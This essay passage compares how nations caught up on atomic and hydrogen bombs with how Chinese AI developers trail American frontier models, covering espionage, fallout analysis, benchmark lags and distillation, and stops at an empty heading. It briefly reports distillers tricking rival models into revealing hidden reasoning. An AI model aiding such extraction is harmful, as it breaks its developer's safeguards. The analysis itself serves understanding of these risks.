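Livermore's early history supports the study less than it first seems to. When the laboratory opened in 1952, staff with the right clearances could read what Los Alamos had written. Livermore's first two bombs still failed in 1953, one so badly that the tower holding it was left standing, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. But Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that Livermore's designers wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos. Their failures show the danger of trying new ideas without experience, but are weak evidence about whether the same people could have copied an old bomb.

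MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which counts against a strong version of their argument. Copying may explain some of these successes, since Soviet and British designers stayed fairly close to Fat Man, but not the French one, because France apparently copied nobody.

The length of these programmes is weak evidence of how long it takes to design a bomb, because almost every country had to make fissile material at the same time. The Soviet programme, for example, ended up waiting for plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise this problem and decline to say how many years a design takes.

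MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees also had jobs and laboratories to protect. Some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that designers could learn their trade only through tests was a good argument for more tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists they met never claimed that programs were enough. Spinardi (1998) later wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that disagreements about how much this knowledge matters correspond to people's interests.

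A more serious limitation is that most of the interviewees had designed compact modern weapons, which a small error can ruin. A first bomb can be bigger and cruder. Dobson said his team "weren't trying to get fancy". Their bomb would have been too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it. The designers' testimony is therefore better evidence about maintaining an advanced arsenal than about building a first bomb.

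Hymans (2012) offers another explanation for slow programmes. At least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and the successful ones have generally taken much longer than expected, even though nuclear equipment and knowledge had spread around the world. Hymans blames rulers in developing countries who undermined the professionalism of their scientists and technicians. The two explanations overlap, because a project that drives away its best engineers also loses their unwritten skills.

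In a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. This moderate view fits the evidence better than the idea of reinvention. He adds that the obstacle shrinks as manufacturers build skill into standard equipment. At Los Alamos, a group of women spent weeks working through the arithmetic for implosion on hand-operated calculators, while the Livermore team could use a computer twenty years later.

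### How both can be right

The experiment and the interviews concern different parts of the work. Oppenheimer's guess that about six people could handle the theory looks reasonable, given that three people produced a design at Livermore. The early plans for Los Alamos were wrong about the rest of the work, which the Livermore team never had to do.

Frank saw no contradiction. He told audiences that after the war many people had believed the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on.

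Both findings are reasons to value stolen plans less. Good physicists can work out much of a design themselves, and a country without skilled engineers cannot make full use of someone else's. Plans are most valuable to a capable team that is in a hurry and cannot risk a failed test, like Khariton's in 1945. But even such a team cannot ask a document questions, as Chinese designers could ask their Soviet lecturers. AI companies can similarly learn from a rival's former employees what its papers leave out.

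## How other countries caught up in fission and hydrogen bombs

Britain and France tested their first atomic bombs after the Soviet Union but before China. British scientists had helped design the American bomb, while the French had seen much less of the wartime work, so comparing the two countries helps show how much that experience mattered. These four countries and the United States all went on to build hydrogen bombs, which gives a second set of dates to compare.

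| Country | Decision | First fission test | Time taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Time after fission test | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1942 | July 1945 | 3 years 6 months | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | British research and scientists, refugees from Europe |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | Stolen designs, German uranium and specialists |
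| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | Wartime work in the Manhattan Project |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | A few scientists' wartime work in Canada, published research |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | Soviet plants, training and lectures |

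The decision dates mark when each government committed itself to a bomb, and some are firmer than others. Roosevelt gave written approval in January 1942, Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and a secret committee of British ministers decided in January 1947. For China, the table uses the earliest possible starting date, Mao's approval of a weapons programme. The French date is the weakest. Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister, held a meeting in December 1954 that favoured a bomb, but no French government ordered a test until April 1958.

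The hydrogen bomb dates are for each country's first successful test of the modern two-stage type. Britain had tested a two-stage device in May 1957, but its yield was disappointing.

### Britain and France

About twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who later led Britain's bomb designers. In August 1946 the law that created the American Atomic Energy Commission ended the sharing of weapons data with other countries, including Britain, but the British designers kept what they had learned. They had the unwritten skill that Khariton's team lacked, yet they took nearly two years longer than the Soviet Union.

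Much of the delay came from the need to produce plutonium. Britain had to build reactors and a chemical plant at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, and these delivered their first plutonium in early 1952, a few months before the test. British designers therefore could not have tested a bomb much sooner, however well they remembered their work at Los Alamos.

France had no returning bomb designers, but a few French scientists had learned about reactors and plutonium chemistry while working for part of the war on a British and Canadian project in Montreal. France set up an atomic energy commission in October 1945 and started its first plutonium-producing reactor in 1956. Its first bomb had a force of about 70,000 tons of TNT, more than any other country's first test.

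France took seven months less than Britain to get from the decision to build a bomb to its first test, although it knew far less about the American design. The comparison favors France because its atomic energy commission had been at work for nine years before the decision, while Britain's research establishment was only about a year old. France also started late enough to read a great deal of published research. Even so, Britain's first-hand experience of the American bomb gave it no visible advantage in speed.

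### Whether anyone beat the Manhattan Project

Gordin observes that no later country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project, which he puts at three and a half years. The dates in the table support this, but the Soviet programme was only three months slower if the American count starts in October 1941, when Roosevelt approved further work. France would be much faster than either if its count began with the order of April 1958, but by then it already had a working plutonium reactor. The United States was also faster than the Soviet Union when counting from the first government-backed research, taking five years and nine months from October 1939, against almost seven years from Stalin's order of 1942.

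All four countries that followed the United States knew that a fission bomb would work. The Soviet Union also had the plans, and Britain had people who had helped to draw them up. Yet none of the four built a bomb faster than the United States, which had started without a demonstration or a design, probably because producing fissile material takes so long. This is evidence against the idea that a demonstration or a stolen design makes the job quick.

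But the comparison doesn't show that outside help saved no time. Without spies, the Soviet Union might have taken six years, so spying could have saved it time and still left it slower than the United States. Britain, France and China also had smaller economies than wartime America and less reason to hurry, so they could be expected to take longer even with the same knowledge. This explanation fits the Soviet Union less well because it did hurry, although it was short of uranium.

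Help may also have saved money rather than time. The United States had to pay for several routes to fissile material at once because it could not tell which would work. Britain and France knew that plutonium worked, so they could concentrate on it for their first bombs.

### The hydrogen bomb as a second test

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join together. It is a better test than the fission bomb of what a secret is worth, because every country that built a hydrogen bomb already had reactors, fissile material and a bomb factory, and mainly lacked an idea for a design that worked.

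The United States spent years on a hydrogen bomb design that did not work. From 1942 to 1950 the physicist Edward Teller favoured the "Super", in which a fission bomb would heat one end of a long cylinder of deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and fusion would spread along it. Calculations in 1950 showed that the reaction would probably die out, and that starting it would take huge amounts of tritium, a much rarer form of hydrogen. According to Hirsch and Mathews (1990) in *The H-Bomb*, a reactor making one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised a workable two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel.

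Klaus Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, so he could pass on only the early hydrogen bomb design, which failed. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during the war, argued in a secret history of 1952 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way. Edward Teller disagreed. He pointed out that Fuchs had worked on research that later proved important, and he thought the early design was closer to the one that worked than Bethe admitted. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that both men had a stake in the answer. If Teller was right, opponents of his early work such as Oppenheimer had wasted an American lead, but if Bethe was right, they had been sensible to doubt that work.

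Soviet documents mostly support Bethe. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* draws on archives and on his own experience as a designer of the first Soviet two-stage bomb. He reports that in March 1948 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the Super. The description included one element of the later solution, but Soviet scientists preferred a simpler arrangement and never analysed that part. It also wrongly assumed that fusion would spread through the fuel. Five Soviet groups helped show that the design could not work, and the programme dropped it only around the end of 1953, three years after the Americans had lost faith in it.

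The stolen papers helped the Soviet programme more through their effect on its organisation than through their technical content, which was misleading. They reached Stalin in April 1948, and in June the government ordered a new theoretical group to start work within 48 hours. The papers thus helped to bring in Andrei Sakharov, who was a member of the group. By the autumn he had proposed a different and better design, the Sloika or "layer cake", which alternated layers of fusion fuel and uranium.

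Goncharov also gives an example of espionage providing little advantage over published research. In March 1949 Khariton asked for two physicists to see stolen measurements of how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. Beria's officials withheld the documents but sent the physicists the figures without naming the source. The figures arrived on 27 April, 12 days after an American journal had published similar ones. They were still valuable because they showed that a fuel another member of the group had proposed was far better than he had thought.

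### What announcements and tests told the Soviet Union

The Soviet government decided to build a hydrogen bomb only after President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue work on one, and it gave the order within a month. Nobody had yet shown that such a bomb was possible, and the main American design was about to fail, so the Soviets were responding to American intentions. This strengthens the suspicion that Stalin reacted to Hiroshima partly out of fear, and not only because it proved that an atomic bomb would work.

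The first American hydrogen bomb test, code-named Mike, took place on 1 November 1952. It released the energy of more than ten million tons of TNT, but the device weighed some 80 tons and no aircraft could have carried it. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, Beria told his scientists a month later to make every effort on the layer cake design. He wrongly believed that the Americans had tested something similar. The test led Soviet scientists to work harder on a design that could not match Mike's.

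The layer cake exploded on 12 August 1953 with a force of 400,000 tons of TNT, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. If it counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet catch-up lag was nine months; otherwise it was three years. Bethe, who led the American analysis, called it a large boosted fission weapon, since about 80% of its energy came from fission. Wellerstein and Geist reply that the same was true of Mike, and that Americans had political reasons to belittle the Soviet bomb. But only a two-stage bomb could be built to almost any size, and Soviet designers gave up the layer cake once they had the two-stage design. The three-year figure is therefore better for comparing countries.

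On 1 March 1954 the United States tested another very powerful bomb, code-named Bravo, and this time the test helped Soviet designers find the right approach. They had just abandoned the Super and were struggling to enlarge the layer cake. Goncharov writes that Bravo convinced them that an effective method existed and that it had to involve two stages. They had already sketched a two-stage design in January, with an atomic bomb at one end and something like a layer cake at the other, but they didn't find the right way to carry energy between the two until March and April.

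The two American tests had different effects because the Soviet designers knew more by the time of the second. News that something works is most useful to a follower who has already ruled out the alternatives. Once the designers had the idea, they needed about 20 months to test it, the same as the Americans, so their three-year lag came from the time they took to find it. The layer cake had helped by giving them a suitable fuel and methods of calculation.

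### Whether fallout gave away the design

Debris from a nuclear explosion in the open air drifts around the world, and rivals can collect it to learn about the bomb's design. Hirsch and Mathews argue that Mike's fallout may have given the Soviet Union the secret that Fuchs could not, since a skilled chemist could tell from the debris that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe told them that this compression was the key to the design, and that he would expect a country to need about three years to study the debris and build a bomb.

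American experience made the idea plausible. Vannevar Bush, a leading government science adviser, had headed a panel that studied debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb and learned a good deal about how it was made. He and Oppenheimer had urged the government to postpone the Mike test, and both expected the Soviets to learn from it. Bush also hoped for an agreement not to test hydrogen bombs, which he thought would be self-enforcing because each side could detect the other's explosions.

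According to Bethe, Britain did learn this way. The United States used to give Britain debris from Soviet tests for a second opinion. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that debris from the Soviet test of 1955 had given them the idea for their own hydrogen bomb. This is one man's memory of a conversation, and his dates are imprecise. He thought Britain had needed about three years after studying the debris, but its successful test came only two years after the Soviet one.

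Hirsch and Mathews admit that they cannot show the Soviets used debris from Mike. A Soviet physics journal translated their article in 1991, and its editors hoped that weapons designers would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov did so in 1996 in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. In Goncharov's account, published the same year, the designers reach the idea by elimination and calculation, without help from debris. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow after Mike, hoping to learn something from it, but that a chemist had absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

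These men had reason to defend their originality, so a secret report from the time is better evidence. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), in *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, describe work between March and June 1954 as the first comprehensive Soviet study of debris. Soviet scientists had detected a trace of Mike's fallout, but only in March 1953, four months after the test. In 1954 they flew aircraft with special filters 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China, and found radioactivity at about a hundredth of the expected concentration. The designers had the two-stage idea by April, while this work was under way. An early result from Bravo could conceivably have reached them in time, but a careful analysis of Mike probably did not.

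The most telling evidence, from Wellerstein and Geist, is that even after Soviet scientists had developed a two-stage bomb, they were unsure whether the American ones worked on the same principle. They would hardly have had that doubt if they had learned the principle from American fallout. Their uncertainty also counts against later claims that an undiscovered spy gave them the design. The Soviet security services never produced such a spy, though they would have liked to take credit away from Sakharov after he became a dissident.

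The fallout argument is therefore probably wrong about the Soviet Union but may be right about Britain. Either way, testing a bomb sometimes revealed something about how it worked. How much a rival learned depended on whether it could collect good samples and had scientists who could interpret them.

### China's 32 months and France's eight years

China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic bomb, which Bethe called a puzzle. Part of the explanation is that a group at the Institute of Atomic Energy had started on the theory in December 1960, almost four years before the first atomic test, so the whole effort took about six and a half years. The gap between the first American atomic and hydrogen bomb tests, by contrast, overstates how long the work took, because the United States gave the hydrogen bomb little priority for several years after the war. The Mike test came 33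 months after Truman announced the hydrogen bomb program, almost the same as the interval between China's two tests.

France took eight and a half years to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, although it had tested an atomic bomb before China and had the same public evidence that hydrogen bombs worked. By 1959 a physicist had published an analysis of debris from the Mike test in an open journal. Bethe thought France was slowed because it collected fallout on the ground instead of from aircraft and received no samples from the United States. But France also gave the project less priority, put few theorists on it, and had no highly enriched uranium of its own until 1967. China had produced its own more than three years earlier, so the Soviet-aided plant at Lanzhou may have hastened China's hydrogen bomb too.

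According to later accounts by French participants, a senior British weapons scientist let them know in 1967 that they were on the right track, after a French engineer had already proposed a workable design. If the account is right, he gave them a reason to stop pursuing alternatives, much as the Bravo test had done for the Soviets. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

The Soviet Union, Britain and China each lagged the United States by less time on the hydrogen bomb than on the atomic bomb, measured from the first American test of each weapon. The Soviet lag fell from four years to three, the British from seven to five, and the Chinese from 19 to under 15. France's lag rose from about 14 and a half years to nearly 16. Much of the improvement probably came from the industry that each country had already built for its atomic bomb, which meant it did not have to start again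 with uranium ore.

### Statistical studies of nuclear aid

Five countries are too few to separate the effect of help from the effects of wealth and determination. Political scientists have tried to separate them by comparing many countries year by year, including those that never built a bomb. In 2009 Matthew Kroenig studied "sensitive assistance," his term for help with bomb design, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help in building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Using data for the second half of the 20th century, he found that countries receiving such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that received none.

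Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian aid the same year, using more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that recipients were more likely both to start and to complete a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats. China fits this finding well, since Mao accepted a peaceful research reactor with weapons in mind.

Both studies rely on very few successes. Only about seven countries first acquired nuclear weapons in those five decades, and just three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, are clear cases of sensitive assistance. Japan, Taiwan, Iraq and Brazil also received such help but built no bomb. Governments that want weapons are more likely to look for help, so aid may partly be a sign of their determination. Both studies allow for wealth and military rivalry, but nobody can measure how badly a government wanted a bomb.

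The studies also address a different question from the Soviet and Chinese cases. They estimate whether aid makes a country more likely to get the bomb, not how many years it saves, and they do not measure theft. Comparing only the five countries in the table cannot show whether aid makes success more likely, because all five succeeded. A country that received good plans and then gave up would also be evidence of what plans are worth, but the table leaves out such countries because they have no test date.

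Even a much larger sample could not isolate the effect of a demonstration, because every programme after August 1945 had the same one.

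## How AI developers have caught up with leading models

There are many more cases of catching up in AI than in nuclear weapons, because developers release a new leading model every few months. Testers can give the leader's and the follower's models the same tasks, so the lag is fairly easy to measure, but its causes are as hard to separate as they were for the bomb.

### How far behind the followers are

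In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. This method treats close scores as ties. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

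The lag also depends on where the count starts. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index. That was just above OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a score of 150, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November with 153.5. Counted from GPT-5's release, the lag is more than eight months. Epoch counts from the day a better model replaced GPT-5 at the top, which on these scores makes the lag about five months.

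Government testers usually estimate how far a model trails by finding an older leading model with similar results and comparing release dates. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4 Pro from DeepSeek, four to seven months behind leading models in cyberattack skills. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

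GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag than V4 Pro on both of the institute's tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than another model seven months older, which had not been a leader in cyber skills even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was longer than the headline range.

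CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests a wider set of skills. In May 2026 it placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, although the model looked only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public, so developers could not easily have trained for them. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

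CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but matched one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Published | Tester | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since 2023, many skills | 3 months |
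| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, many skills | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January, many skills | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, many skills | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
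| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures largely describe the same few developers. When Epoch AI compared countries instead, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The shorter estimates of the lag are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public software test, close to GPT-5.5's 81%, but 42% on a non-public one, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both models scored above 95% on three mathematics tests, so those tests could not show a lag. American companies also hold some models back for months before releasing them,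 so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lag.

The gap also varies widely between skills, which a single number doesn't show. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the best American models built exploits giving an attacker full control in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

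### Why a lag does not reveal its cause

A six-month lag could have several explanations. The follower may have copied the leader and would otherwise have been a year behind. It may have worked independently from published research, with fewer chips. Or both may have bought similar training data, the follower later and more cheaply. These explanations imply different counterfactuals but could all produce the same test scores.

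A follower's strengths don't show how it caught up either. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) observes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science, mathematics and software, and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because technical skills may be easier to extract from another model's answers. But a company with limited compute might also focus on the skills customers pay for, and CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot distinguish the two explanations. Training for well-known public tests would produce a similar pattern.

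### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The clearest case of developers matching a capability after seeing it demonstrated began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI announced that it had taught the model to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. It also said that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning, and it published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. But it did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to keep the full version from competitors.

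Rivals therefore knew not only that such a model was possible, but also which kind of training to try and that using more compute for it would help. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later and released the full model, DeepSeek-R1, with its weights on 20 January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. It also reports that open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

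DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had made R1. It started with V3, a general model it had finished the month before, and gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. It used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without showing the model any examples of good reasoning. This produced an experimental version, R1-Zero, whose success rate on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71% during training. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained V3 on several thousand worked examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further examples.

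If that account is accurate, the main step did not need OpenAI's outputs, because the reward came from checking answers. Other groups soon reproduced the effect on much smaller models. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning technique in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. By then it had a suitable method and would soon have a strong model to apply it to, so learning that the approach worked helped it a great deal.

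OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation in 2026. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning from OpenAI's models when reviewers for the journal *Nature* raised the question in 2025, but it acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained text written by other AI models. V3 could have learned useful patterns from that text before the reinforcement learning began. OpenAI's public statements don't include enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether DeepSeek did more than this.

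DeepSeek had no access to o1's full reasoning, so it probably did not copy that reasoning wholesale, though it could still have used o1's answers and summaries. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that a capable follower can match a new kind of model in months without access to the leader's method, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any of the leader's outputs.

DeepSeek's paper also included a small test of how much distillation helps. DeepSeek took an open-weight model about a twentieth the size of R1. The model solved 47% of the competition problems after reinforcement learning of its own, and 73% when it was trained on R1's answers instead. But R1 was far more capable than the small model, and a company whose best model is only a few months behind has less to learn from each answer.

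### How much distillation explains

A developer that distils a rival's model sends it large numbers of prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. It can try to trick the rival's model into revealing its reasoning, and train on that too. According to CNAS, the developer can also use the rival's model to clean up other training data or to mark the new model's answers during reinforcement learning. Marking is especially valuable on long tasks, because a simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether someone has correctly rewritten a large program.

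In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging 16 million messages with its models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the messages contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Google separately disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, which would be 1 to 2.5 billion tokens by Lambert's method.

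CNAS compares the harvested text with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train R1. CNAS writes that even a third of Anthropic's total would be larger by "orders of magnitude", but a third would in fact be about eight to 21 times as large. The companies did not take equal shares, either. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges, which leaves about three million, or 28 to 75 billion tokens, for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. R1's examples were also selected for quality, whereas nobody outside the companies knows how much of the harvested text was fit for training.

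In September 2026, according to ChinaTalk, a campaign attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, over nine times the February total, and focused on software engineering and long tasks. ChinaTalk also reports that Xiaomi had collected its customers' coding sessions with an American model.

These figures are good evidence that the companies thought distillation was worth the effort. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market would be unlikely to make this effort if it brought no benefit. But the effort shows only that they expected a benefit, not how large the benefit was, just as the thousands of pages in Soviet intelligence files do not show how many years the spying saved.

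CNAS's other evidence is suggestive but limited. A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. Epoch AI has tested some publicly available distilled models and found gains on particular benchmarks. China also has fewer companies that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models instead.

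American companies have tried to limit the data that distillers can collect from their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have reduced this data by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Neither figure measures how much the followers have lost. Resellers known in China as transfer stations still offer access through networks of false accounts, and ordinary customers also use these resellers, which makes distillers harder to identify. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect a model's programming skills, because customers need to see the code and the commands that the model runs.

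### Theft of secrets and of weights

Public records show that people have stolen AI secrets, but not that a rival gained months from the theft. In the best-documented case, a jury convicted former Google employee Linwei Ding on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying thousands of pages to a personal account while he was starting his own company in China. The verdict did not establish that any Chinese developer trained a better model because of the files he took.

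There is also no public evidence of what anyone did with the information taken from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. A method that can be described in one sentence is much harder to trace than a file, because a thief could use it without leaving any sign in the finished model.

Neither case involved stolen weights. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, warned a congressional commission that China may want to steal weights, but cited no instance. As a reason to expect attempts, Lohn noted that Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cyber skills, without making it generally available. A government that wanted to examine the model could not simply pay to use it.

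In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto public file-sharing sites about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. LLaMA was not a frontier model, and Meta had already given many people access to it, so the leak is weak evidence of how well companies guard their best models.

The measured lags suggest that no Chinese company has stolen a leading model and released it as its own. That would have cut the gap to weeks, and Epoch AI has never found it below four months. But a more careful thief could use the stolen model in private, or distil it into a model that would look like ordinary progress when released later.

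### Publication, open weights and hiring

Developers trying to catch up can get a great deal of help without stealing anything. DeepSeek published the recipe for R1 along with the finished model, and anyone could train on its outputs. This makes it difficult to count which developers depend on which others. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has learned what it can from an American model, other Chinese companies can learn the same things from that company's open weights. A developer could therefore benefit from American outputs without having an account with an American company.

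American companies also learn from Chinese publications, particularly about saving compute. According to ChinaTalk, American companies still contribute far more than they take, because they can run more experiments. If so, publication should help the followers more than the leaders, but nobody has estimated the effect in months.

The evidence on researchers is also hard to convert into months. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and that more of them now stay there to work, so some of the skill that keeps Chinese developers close to the frontier is their own. Lohn writes that the Chinese government has used inducements and pressure to bring researchers back from abroad, but also blames American policies for driving foreign talent away.

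Hiring is still the usual way to acquire tacit knowledge, but Lohn expects this to change. Companies are writing down how they work so that AI systems can do more of the work, which records some of their employees' experience in files. A spy who could once have stolen only blueprints might then also steal some of the knowledge needed to use them.

### What chip shortages have and have not done

Chinese developers have stayed close to the leading models with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch estimates that training it took 11 times as much compute, but labels that estimate speculative. Part of the difference is due to Kimi K2.5 coming later, since the compute needed to reach a given level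 falls every year. The comparison does not show whether Moonshot invented the more efficient methods, read about them or got them by distillation.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how far behind China would be without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, it reckoned that American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, relying partly on experiments like the one in DeepSeek's paper, that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or six and a half months. The estimate that China's lag would double without distillation comes from this calculation. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain more than this from following the Americans, since distillation is only one way to do so.

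The estimate depends heavily on the compute ratio, which is uncertain. Suppose each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months to the lead. A ratio of 16 to one is four doublings, so a 13-month lead means each doubling adds three and a quarter months. Parrack's ratio of nine to one would then give a lead of only about ten months. If Chinese models are six and a half months behind, all the help they get from following the Americans would save them less than four months. The experiments behind IFP's figure also involve small models learning from much stronger ones, so they may exaggerate what a large Chinese developer gains.

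China's chip shortage is real, but outside restrictions are only partly responsible. Lohn testified that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. The United States loosened its controls in late 2025, but the commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. China appears to be accepting a shortage now to build up its own chip industry.

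Events in late 2026 may provide a better test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes new American rules against renting chips in other Asian countries to Chinese developers. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The article suggests that the lag, put at three to six months, could grow to as much as nine, but the source of the nine-month figure is unclear. American developers were tightening their defences against distillation in the same period, so if the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

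### Who is giving the evidence

Most of the direct evidence on distillation comes from the companies that say they are its victims. Their accusations may well be true, since they can see who uses their models and outsiders cannot. But they compete with cheaper Chinese models and gain if governments treat those models as copies. Anthropic says China is close behind because of distillation and gaps in export controls, and argues that stopping distillation and closing those gaps could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

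Chinese developers have the opposite interest. Several of them deny that distillation explains their progress, and Z.ai, which is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, rated GLM-5.2's coding ability much higher than CAISI did. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, but this is a difference in scores and doesn't show how many months it would take to close. DeepSeek's admission that V4 was three to six months behind deserves more weight because the company had nothing to gain from it.

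Commentators also have policy preferences. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both argue that the United States has room to slow down, a position that is easier to defend if China depends on American work. CNAS wants sanctions on distillers, which gives it a reason to stress the threat. CAISI is an American government body, but its main findings are about the size of the lag, and it and the British institute independently chose the same American model for comparison when assessing GLM-5.2's cyber skills.

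### What data would separate copying from independent work

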